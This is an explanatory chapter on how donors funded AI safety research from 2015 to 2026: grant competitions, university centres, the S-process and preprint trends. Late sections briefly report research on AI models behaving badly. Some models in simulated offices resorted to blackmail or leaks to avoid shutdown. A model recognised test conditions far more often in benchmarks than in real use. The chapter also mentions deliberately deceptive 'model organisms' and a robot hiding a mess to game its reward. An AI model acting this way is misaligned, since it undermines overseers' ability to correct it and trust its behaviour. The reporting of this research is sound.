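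About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Reviewers invited the strongest quarter of them to write full proposals. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the competition. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why. Staff read the first-round proposals and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Open Philanthropy saw the competition as the first attempt to pay openly for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it did not want good applicants to leave demoralised.

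Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Without the top-up, each short project that won a grant would have left some of the later money unallocated, because a one-year project draws only on the first year's money.

It also gave Open Philanthropy some say over who won. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought that the four would probably not have passed the first round without him.

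Open Philanthropy, the second funder, also disclosed many personal ties to applicants. For example, MIRI had submitted two proposals, and its executive director shared a house with two research analysts at GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy had grown. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, but Open Philanthropy was closer to some applicants than a public agency would normally allow.

### The winners

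The winners included leaders of the AI profession. Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American body for AI researchers, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University was a past president. Francesca Rossi was president of the organisation that ran the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Rossi said in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that the programme filled a gap in international funding.

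Grants also went to people already committed to AI safety, including Benja Fallenstein of MIRI; Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center; and Nick Bostrom, whose Oxford institute, FHI, received the largest award. A sample of the sums the panel recommended shows the range.

| Lead researcher | Institution | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford, jointly with Cambridge | A research centre on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
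| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Systems that learn what people want | $342,727 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations | $200,000 |
| Wendell Wallach | Yale | Control of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Anna Salamon | Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Michael Webb | Stanford | Economic effects of AI | $76,318 |
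| Moshe Vardi | Rice | AI and the future of work | $69,000 |

Dietterich's project, for example, served both audiences. Early AI researchers studied problems such as chess, in which the designer knows everything about the world in advance. From the 1980s they used probabilities to handle uncertainty, but only about possibilities that somebody had thought to list. Dietterich wanted systems that could recognise when they had met something not on the list, act cautiously and ask a person for help. A self-driving car needs this ability, and so would a far more powerful machine. Dietterich was also the critic who later refused to answer AI Impacts' survey, so his grant is no evidence that he shared Musk's fears.

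Russell worked on the problem of machines that pursue the wrong objective. His group modelled a person and a robot as two players in a game (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*). The robot's only aim is to give the person what she wants, but it does not know what that is and has to learn it from her behaviour.

The group then used the same idea to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan would benefit its owner by 10 points and a 40% chance that it would harm her by 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2 points (6 minus 4). If it first announces the plan and she stops it whenever it is bad, the expected value rises to 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working. This benefit disappears if the robot is certain of its objective, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes.

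Russell's group published the basic model at NIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, in 2016. That spring, Russell taught a graduate course on the subject to about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, and the group kept meeting every week. The donors' $342,727 had helped pay for a research topic that a young academic could build a career on. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the doctoral student who was the NIPS paper's first author, later joined the faculty at MIT.

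### Judging the results

Eighteen months after the awards, the Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by grantees and 87 workshops they had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy reviewed the 37 projects at about the same time and judged four especially likely to help the field grow. It thought nine more were promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations within effective altruism who would quite likely have done similar work anyway.

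Its main concern was that some researchers may have relabelled their existing work as AI safety and then carried on as before. Any new funder runs this risk, and the 2015 rules increased it by accepting proposals on near-term problems from people with no record in the subject. Relabelling still has some value to a field seeking academic legitimacy, because students can use the term "AI safety" more safely once a respected professor applies it to her own work, but it adds much less to knowledge about controlling advanced systems.

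The competition's grants were also small by academic standards. Many winning projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected to pay for one graduate student. The institute let universities add at most 15% for overheads, whereas American universities often add 50% to the direct cost of research when charging federal agencies. Reviewers also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Because of these limits, several applicants considered withdrawing, and some strong teams from leading institutions did so between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure to keep budgets low might partly explain why few winning projects involved deep learning, which was then becoming the dominant method in AI.

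Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language similar to the institute's in one of its own calls for proposals. An NSF programme director had approached him partly because of the open letter of January 2015, so the letter may have influenced the agency more than the grants did. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the competition had influenced a military research programme on explainable AI, but acknowledged that it had no evidence of a causal link.

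### Safety in the language of machine learning

The gap in deep learning mattered because young researchers in the field get jobs largely by publishing at a few machine-learning conferences, where proofs about idealised rational agents seldom fit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the June 2016 paper that helped change the tone of discussion among researchers, proposed research suited to those conferences.

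"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei, by then at Google, wrote with five colleagues, uses an office-cleaning robot to show what could go wrong if designers made ordinary mistakes. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it if its reward depended on seeing no mess. It would need to learn from the little feedback a busy person can give, and to try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might also be dangerous on a factory floor.

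The paper proposed experiments on each of the five problems that a graduate student could run on existing systems. Its argument did not involve human extinction. The last problem is similar to the one Dietterich had won a grant to study, and the first two are small-scale versions of the problem with Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was released as a preprint in 2016 and became influential without going through a conference. Donors played a part in this, though not the largest. Two of the co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, held grants from the 2015 competition. Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy, and he used some of the competition's money for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference that summer. But Google employed half of the co-authors, and its name on the paper probably reassured more machine-learning researchers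 than any grant did.

Small sums helped bring safety researchers and machine-learning researchers together. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute — General Support* describes a plan to spend about $20,000 on sending safety researchers to machine-learning conferences.

### Centres and students

Donors who wanted AI safety research to last began to pay for university centres, because a professor on a project grant may turn to something else when the money ends after two or three years. A centre has a director and permanent staff, and it carries the university's name.

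The first university centre in the field was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on Bostrom, traces FHI's origins to a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from the technology writer James Martin. In 2015, a grant competition funded by Elon Musk gave about £1 million to FHI and Cambridge's existential-risk centre for joint work on AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), this would make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. The field was so small that part of a £1 million grant could do this.

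In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell, whose standing did not depend on the donors. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists seven other professors, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, as co-investigators and collaborators. The grantmaker expected the centre to give curious researchers a place to learn about AI safety, and hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would establish the subject within machine learning. It had been studying how philanthropists built earlier fields, and believed that those who succeeded had very often founded academic centres.

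Russell already had money from the Future of Life Institute, a US defence research agency and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, but he had committed most of it and would not have announced a centre without much more. He had also applied to the NSF for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy funded the centre without waiting for the NSF's answer. It later added $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. It also renewed its support with almost $12 million, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. The three grants total $17.7 million. Open Philanthropy also paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI.

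In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years, about ten times the size of its first grant to Berkeley, to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, published by Open Philanthropy, bases much of its case for the grant on the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Matheny recruited former officials from the CIA and the Pentagon, along with Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

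Georgetown gave the new centre a base in Washington and the standing of an old school of foreign service. The donors were paying for something different from what they had funded at Berkeley. CSET's analysts write for officials, and much of their work concerns foreign technology programmes, which few people would count as AI safety. By the time CSET announced that its funding had passed $100 million, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and former employees worked at the National Security Council and in Congress. This record is good evidence of CSET's standing in government, but weak evidence of whether computer scientists had accepted AI safety.

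Fellowships work on a smaller scale. A doctoral student usually lives on a supervisor's grant and studies what that grant is for. A student with outside funding can choose the topic, and the supervisor can agree without having to pay. The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowships, named after Vitalik Buterin, cover tuition and fees for five years. Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, also lists an annual stipend of $40,000 at British, American and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. Shortlisted candidates can reclaim the application fees for up to five doctoral programmes.

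Schmidt Sciences has stayed closest to the model of the 2015 competition that Musk funded. In 2025 it made 27 AI safety awards, mostly to academics, averaging about $370,000 each, nearly double the 2015 average.

### The closure at Oxford

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. The institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. By its account, the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* reprinted a statement in which Bostrom described a "pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy". He pointed out that most of the team by then were not philosophers, although a philosophy faculty governed them.

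The university said much less. It called the closure a difficult decision, thanked the researchers for an important contribution to an emerging field, and expected others at Oxford to continue the work. It did not publicly explain the hiring freeze, so nearly all the detail comes from people who lost their institute. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, warns in the final report that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. But he puts some of the blame on the institute itself, which he thought should have put more effort into university politics, according to The Decoder's summary of the report in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*.

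A likely cause of the quarrel is the mismatch that Bostrom described. Donors had paid for an interdisciplinary group that wanted to grow quickly, but a philosophy faculty had to employ its members, house them and answer for them. Berkeley's centre was less exposed to this problem because its director and most of his colleagues were already professors in the departments where their subject belonged. Embarrassment over the donor Sam Bankman-Fried cannot have started the quarrel, since the freeze began two years before his exchange FTX collapsed. Lack of money does not explain it either, because the faculty had forbidden the institute to raise any.

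Some of FHI's work survived by leaving. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, became an independent organisation.

### Academic standing in 2026

Universities now treat AI safety as a respectable subject, but most of the money no longer goes to them. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Student interest is the clearest sign that this has changed. In the same article, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and said that academia was not short of students. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, though the article is sharply critical of the field.

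Evidence on hiring is thinner and consists mainly of individual careers, because nobody seems to have counted the academic posts. Steinhardt joined Berkeley's faculty, Hadfield-Menell went to MIT, and Saphra was about to take up a professorship at Boston University when she spoke to Transformer. These were ordinary computer science appointments, which suggests that departments judged the work good by their own standards. Donors had supported some of these researchers as students. They would probably have won posts in some branch of machine learning anyway, so the money is more likely to have affected what they study than whether they became professors.

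Some academics have adapted to the demand. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 about the appeal of one popular kind of interpretability research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

Public agencies have started to award competitive grants for AI safety research, often with private partners. The British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and has since raised the total to £27 million and named the first 60 recipients. Its partners include Britain's national research funder, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. In the United States, Transformer found that federal agencies had limited interest in alignment research. The 2015 organisers had set out to pay for work that public agencies would reject, a description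 that is still largely accurate in the United States but much less so in Britain.

The largest private sums have moved to non-profits. FAR.AI, a research organisation founded in 2022, secured more than $30 million of commitments in 2025 and planned to double its research staff of 15 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). One of its backers was CSET, so a university centre created by a donor was funding research outside universities. Coefficient Giving's three grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley totalled far less than FAR.AI's commitments, and its 2026 grant of $160 million to Resolution was about nine times as large as the three combined.

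Companies also draw researchers away from universities. A typical doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". Krueger said that many researchers think they must join a company to study the best models, although some company employees report little more access than academics have. Anca Dragan, one of the professors listed in the original Berkeley grant, went on to lead safety research at Google DeepMind.

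Large machine-learning conferences include safety papers in their main programmes, and the AAAI, whose presidents were among the 2015 winners, introduced a special track on AI alignment for its 2025 conference. But many safety researchers post their results online and never submit them, partly because even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. The lack of a publication is therefore weak evidence that the profession rejected the work. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities in 2023 why they did not publish in the usual venues, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

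## How grantmakers chose the research questions, and whether research followed the money

Donors who funded university centres and fellowships also had to choose which research to fund, or find someone to choose for them. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna rely on the professional staff of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn relies on panels of part-time advisers and an algorithm that combines their judgments. Grant and publication records suggest that these choices mattered a great deal for research on AI policy and for some new kinds of technical work, but much less for interpretability, which AI companies built up largely with their own money.

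### Choosing a cause, then a question

Open Philanthropy compared possible causes by their importance (the amount of harm or benefit at stake), neglectedness (how little other people already spend on the problem) and tractability (how much difference extra money would probably make). A grantmaker who applies all three criteria will pass over a terrible problem if nobody knows how to reduce it or if other donors already pay for the best projects.

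In 2015 AI risk seemed important and neglected, the qualities that had first drawn GiveWell to the subject, but the case for its tractability was weaker. Staff could list projects a donor might fund, such as technical research, policy research and summer schools, but the field had few results by which to judge them. They argued that extreme uncertainty and very large stakes together were a reason to prepare anyway. The weakness of this argument is that a high enough estimate of the stakes can justify almost any project that might help.

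Open Philanthropy used the three criteria to choose a cause, then turned to its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, for research questions. They recommended work on systems that learn people's values, so that programmers need not write the goals by hand, and on systems that can judge how confident to be in their answers. The following year, Open Philanthropy funded Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, which specialised in learning values.

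Amodei also suggested that governments' military and strategic use of advanced AI might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had not focused on it. Open Philanthropy later gave CSET, Georgetown's centre on technology and national security, about three times as much as it gave Russell's centre in total.

Coefficient Giving's staff still find most of its grants themselves. They study an area, decide what it lacks and approach people who might supply it. This lets them support an organisation before it exists, as they did at Georgetown, but a good researcher they have never heard of may have no way to get a grant. Macroscopic, the Swiss grantmaker, works in much the same way and doesn't answer most of the proposals it receives.

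Open calls give people the funder doesn't already know a better chance. In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a $40 million call for technical safety research. Coefficient Giving also takes applications for training projects, which it decides on within three months, and from people moving into the field, which it decides on within six weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller grantmaker, has typically made 100 to 200 grants a year of between $5,000 and $200,000, many of them to individuals. But applicants can infer from the wording of a call what the funder wants to hear. Open Philanthropy worried that some winners of the 2015 competition had just relabelled work they were already doing.

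The patrons keep control of the largest decision, how much each broad group of causes receives. Open Philanthropy planned to have staff estimate the important quantities, discuss their differences and calculate median values. It said the results would only inform Moskovitz and Tuna, who would make the final decision through their foundation, Good Ventures.

The neglectedness criterion also makes grant records harder to interpret. A grantmaker that applies it should spend less on a branch of research once companies or governments start funding that branch. Small grants to a popular branch may therefore reflect a belief that others were funding it adequately, rather than a low opinion of the work.

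### The S-process

Tallinn's grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recruits a new panel of "recommenders" for each round. The panel had six members in late 2023 and twelve in both 2024 and 2025. The fund combines their judgments using a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Each recommender draws a marginal value function for each application they assess, a curve showing how much good they expect from the next dollar, given what the project already has. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between, which can never rise.

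The algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving a small sum to the project where another dollar would be most valuable according to their own curves, taking into account what everyone has already given. The panel studies the resulting table of grants, votes on which topics to discuss, debates them, and redraws its curves until the last meeting ends. The patron also draws curves, but for the recommenders instead of the projects. These show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar, and they determine how much money each one controls.

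Suppose Ana and Ben can each direct $50,000, in steps of $10,000, and have applications from three projects: testing, policy and theory. Ana values the first $10,000 at 10 points for testing, 7 for policy and nothing for theory. Ben values it at 9 points for theory, 6 for policy and nothing for testing. Each value falls by 2 points for every $10,000 the project has received, until it reaches zero.

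| Turn | Ana's $10,000 | Ben's $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing (10 points) | Theory (9 points) |
| 2 | Testing (8) | Theory (7) |
| 3 | Policy (7) | Theory (5) |
| 4 | Testing (6) | Policy (4) |
| 5 | Testing (4) | Theory (3) |

On her third turn, Ana switches to policy because two payments have cut the value of another $10,000 for testing to 6 points. Her payment also lowers the policy project's value for Ben, so he waits another turn to support it. The testing and theory projects end up with $40,000 each, and the policy project with $20,000.

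Policy, the only project they both like, therefore receives the least. Ana would have given it $20,000 on her own, but because Ben contributes to it, she can spend more on testing. Theory receives $40,000 although Ana thinks it is worthless. If they had averaged their curves and spent the same $100,000 accordingly, policy and theory would have received $30,000 each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the system deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that its grants do not represent the group's average opinion. This protects unusual ideas, which committees tend to reject, but also bad ideas that have one determined supporter. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but they can't veto it. In 2025 the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio stayed on the final list, with a recommended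 grant of $667,000, even though more than one recommender had disowned it.

Since 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has reduced the effect slightly by adding an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of the other recommenders' curves. This recommender directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round, or about a tenth, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

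MIRI's grants show how much a few supporters can matter. In 2025 the six recommenders on the fund's main panel proposed $46,000 for MIRI, while the three on a smaller panel, the Freedom Track, proposed $1.56 million. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, sat on the main panel, but recommenders must declare conflicts of interest, and their colleagues can vote to exclude them from a decision.

A year earlier the process had recommended only $54,000 for MIRI, all of it from the Freedom Track. Two of that track's three members, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the ethicist Nell Watson, served in both years, so a change of judges probably doesn't fully explain the increase. The track also had about four times as much money to direct in 2025. Most of MIRI's 2025 grant was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too, and the algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges.

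### Where Tallinn's taste enters

A patron who uses the S-process can influence the result without judging any project. In the example above, suppose the patron trusts Ben more and lets him direct $70,000, leaving Ana with $30,000. The testing project's grant then drops from $40,000 to $20,000, although neither recommender has changed their mind.

Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts or ignore the process. In 2023 the recommended grant for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was $223,000, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million. The two men knew each other through the Future of Life Institute, so this was a personal judgment.

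*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* announced a page on Tallinn's giving policies and a commitment covering 2020 to 2024. The priorities he has published more recently include legal and technical limits on AI, such as data centre certification, liability laws and off-switches, and constructive projects, such as AI tools that assist human thinking.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The rest went to varied subjects such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) adds that Tallinn's money has supported a campaign to give rivers legal rights. Few patrons would have chosen that list alone, which suggests that Tallinn does delegate. But he recruits recommenders he respects, so it is hard to tell how independent their focus on AI is of his own.

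Tallinn's influence is clearest in the special panels. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, and for 2025 it expected each to direct between $2 million and $4 million. The Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million and the Freedom recommenders $13.99 million. Because Tallinn's curves determine how much money each recommender controls, this difference probably reflects his opinion of their advice as well as the quality of the applications. For 2026 the fund added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

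The Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to make its judgments useful to other donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended funding beyond what Tallinn had provided.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, lets several donors use the S-process together. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes participants taking turns to fund the best remaining opportunity. Donors or evaluators who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which rewards good judgment only if donors can recognise it.

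More donors do not necessarily mean a wider range of evaluators. The new platform's first evaluators include Mowshowitz and Soares, who both sat on Tallinn's panels in 2025, as well as Habryka and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Donors can bring their own evaluators, and Habryka chooses the rest.

### Reputation and Moskovitz's giving

Habryka, who also runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has argued that concern for reputation narrowed Moskovitz's giving, and that worthwhile projects lost support because they might embarrass him. The argument became public in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller areas that Open Philanthropy had been funding. Moskovitz replied that public-relations risk was too narrow a description of his reasons. He said controversial grants also use up attention, energy and political influence, and that he has less of these to spare than money.

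In both accounts, some projects lost funding for reasons other than the quality of their research. Habryka's organisation was among those affected, so he has a grievance but also first-hand knowledge. The explanation is plausible because Open Philanthropy's staff can rate a project highly and still find that the patrons don't want to be associated with it.

Concerns about reputation have not ruled out funding entirely, though. In 2026 Moskovitz tentatively agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Habryka's platform, and $10 million over its first year if the round went well. *Lightcone Commons* has a rule that no donor can block another donor's grant. Moskovitz would still choose which evaluators or projects received his own money, so he could take part without approving of everything on the platform.

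### Comparing grants with research

Researchers may make no progress on a question that grantmakers choose, or might have worked on it anyway. The best available way to test whether research followed the money is to use the 2026 dataset behind the earlier estimate of $763.6 million in total grants. Its compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, major papers and the founding of organisations, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. For each entry, the compiler gave a source and noted their confidence in it.

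The compiler also searched an online preprint archive for terms associated with 23 research directions, and ran one combined search that counted each AI safety paper only once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the directions in the table, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

| Preprints per year | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
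| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| RLHF and reward models | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| All AI safety | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |

The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how hard people looked for them. Most entries for recent years came from current web pages, which are far more detailed than the retrospective accounts available for the early years. Comparing the dataset's nine events before 2014 with its dozens since 2024 is therefore a poor way to measure growth.

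The preprint counts are more useful, but they depend on the search terms. The plain word "interpretability" brought in papers from almost all of machine learning, and removing it cut the count severalfold. The rows also come from different searches, so they can't be added together.

The grant data also has gaps. The dataset has 79 grant entries, fewer than Tallinn's fund made in 2025 alone, and small grants for a particular subject can easily disappear into a larger total. The largest category, at $326.1 million, is field-building, which covers fellowships, training and general government programmes. A student on a general fellowship might work on any of the 18 directions.

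### Branches where money came early

AI governance, the study of laws, policies and institutions for managing AI, is the clearest case of early funding. Grants came to only $0.4 million in 2018 and $1.5 million in 2020. They more than doubled the next year, to $3.6 million, and nearly tripled in 2022, to $10.3 million. By 2023 they had reached $18.4 million, 46 times the 2018 figure. Most of the proportional increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the public interest that followed cannot explain it. The compiler also found that governance funding increased ahead of publications.

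The 46-fold growth looks more dramatic than it was because it started from such a low base. Open Philanthropy's 2019 commitment of $55 million to CSET exceeds the five yearly figures combined. The publication gap may also be overstated, because policy analysts often write for officials and put their reports on their own websites, where a search of scientific preprints would miss them.

Even so, donors clearly funded much of the AI policy research profession before there was much demand for it. Their influence over what governments later did is less certain. Of the 82 non-grant events the compiler recorded from 2024 to mid-2026, 26 concern governance, including many summits, laws and official commitments. Governments had their own reasons to act after ChatGPT's release, though they could draw on people and proposals that donors had already supported.

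AI control is a narrower example. Its researchers look for ways to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to deceive its users. This branch depended more heavily than any other on one donation-funded organisation, Redwood Research, which opened in June 2021 and developed much of the work. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million that year, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023, and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million.

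Redwood did not set out a formal agenda for control research until 2023, about two years after the first of these grants. Open Philanthropy therefore backed a group of researchers and gave them time to find a question; it cannot have chosen control in 2021 and paid Redwood to study it. This is still a form of influence, and probably a common one, but a table that lists each grant under the subject its recipient later became known for will make the donor look more far-sighted than it was.

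The dataset shows no grants before 2024 for evaluations, which test what AI models can do and whether they are dangerous. It then shows about $96.7 million, nearly all in two years. Government bodies gave roughly $76 million of this, Schmidt Sciences $10 million, a fund set up by AI companies $9.2 million, and Open Philanthropy $1.5 million.

Donors supported evaluation work before 2024, although the dataset records no grants for it until then. The third-party evaluator METR began in 2022 as part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and another evaluator, Apollo Research, opened in 2023. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give Apollo $490,000. Donors helped start this work, and governments then funded it on a scale that few donors had attempted. Early evaluators also depended on companies, because they could test models such as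 GPT-4 before release only with the developers' permission.

### Branches that money did not decide

Agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical speciality, lost its central place in AI safety research even though it had early and loyal donors. The dataset lists few events for it after 2021, and the last is MIRI's 2024 decision to shift from technical research to communications and policy. The compiler suggests that donors stopped finding abstract theory convincing once large language models dominated AI.

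Declining donor interest can be only part of the reason. In the compiler's own comparison, agent foundations had more grant money per preprint than the average research direction, and MIRI's annual budget had grown from about $1 million in 2015 to about $7.5 million. Meanwhile, large neural networks had become the systems everybody needed to understand, and researchers could run experiments on them. A young researcher could see results in weeks, while a theorem about ideal agents might take years and never apply to an actual machine.

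Tallinn's money has nevertheless sustained this branch of research. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and $593,000, partly through MIRI, for the Eisenstat Research Program. The total, nearly $1 million, is enough to employ a handful of theorists. The S-process suits such work because a project needs only one or two enthusiastic recommenders to get funding.

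By contrast, commercial demand explains the growth of RLHF research much better than grants do. Christiano and Jan Leike were among the researchers who showed in 2017 that a system could learn a task from human comparisons of its behaviour. Companies later found that the technique made chatbots more helpful, and it became a standard step in training commercial models. The number of preprints rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, although the dataset has no separate grants for the work. Donors did have a small part in Christiano's early career, since he had held one of the 2015 competition's grants.

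### The dispute over interpretability

The compiler calculates the average number of preprints per grant dollar across the whole field. Interpretability, which received $1.04 million in grants, has about 37 times as many preprints as expected at that rate. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that research does not follow donors' money.

The figure of 37 is too high. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announced grants for 2023 include seven with "interpretability" in their names, worth about $413,000 in total. The dataset probably omits them, and if so, adding them would cut the ratio to about 26. Grants paid for little of this research, but it had other funding. The dataset separates venture capital from grants, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability research. Counting that sum would bring the ratio below one.

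Much of the money for interpretability research came from AI companies. Chris Olah published an influential series of papers on the circuits inside image-recognition networks in 2020, then co-founded Anthropic, where his team applied the approach to language models. In 2024 Anthropic showed that it could find and adjust individual concepts inside a working model, and produced a version of its chatbot Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Two months later, Google DeepMind released free interpretability tools, which let researchers without a large budget do similar work.

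Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this popularity is a mistake and blames Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers allied with them. In 2025 he argued that large neural networks, like brains or the weather, may be too complex to explain by studying their smallest parts, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use.

The record supports Hendrycks's claim about Anthropic more than his claim about grantmakers. Anthropic's researchers produced several of the best-known results in interpretability, and its chief executive, Amodei, has promoted the work in public. Direct grants for interpretability were small, but grantmakers have also paid for the training programmes through which many young researchers enter the field. In late 2023, Tallinn's fund gave $885,000 to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, some of whom work on interpretability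 at AI companies. Such grants would count as field-building in the dataset, so Hendrycks may be partly right about grantmakers even though the dataset cannot show it.

The preprint counts also raise some doubt about how exceptional the interpretability boom was. Interpretability had an early lead, but its papers increased about 9.5-fold between 2021 and 2025, while AI safety papers as a whole increased nearly 11-fold. The counts come from separate searches, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that interpretability was crowding out the rest of the field.

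Hendrycks competes for some of the same money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its 2024 round recommended about $2.8 million for his centre and its sister organisation, well over twice the dataset's total for interpretability. He has also promoted a rival method, which studies patterns across a whole network instead of its smallest parts. These interests don't make his scientific criticism wrong, but more recent work has weakened it. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 using this method found that the model took the exchange to be a test in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real conversations. A developer that relied on the benchmarks alone could easily have misjudged how the model would behave in use.

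### What companies study and what donors study

Companies tend to favour research that requires access to their own models or helps them release a product. They have done much of the work on interpretability, RLHF and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise flawed to study the flaw. In 2025 Anthropic also tested 16 models from various developers in simulated offices and found that some resorted to blackmail or leaked information to avoid being shut down. Few outside groups could have paid for a steady series of such experiments when the work began.

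A company can also drop a subject quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on scalable oversight, methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It disbanded the team the following May, after both leaders left. Researchers elsewhere took up parts of the work, but no donor could have replaced the computing power.

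Donors have more often paid for research that companies have little reason to fund, such as policy analysis, abstract theory and scrutiny of the companies. In 2025, Tallinn made a $371,000 grant for AI Lab Watch, which monitors how well AI developers keep their safety commitments. A grantmaker's decision can determine whether work in these areas happens at all, while in interpretability it mostly affects who else works on it.

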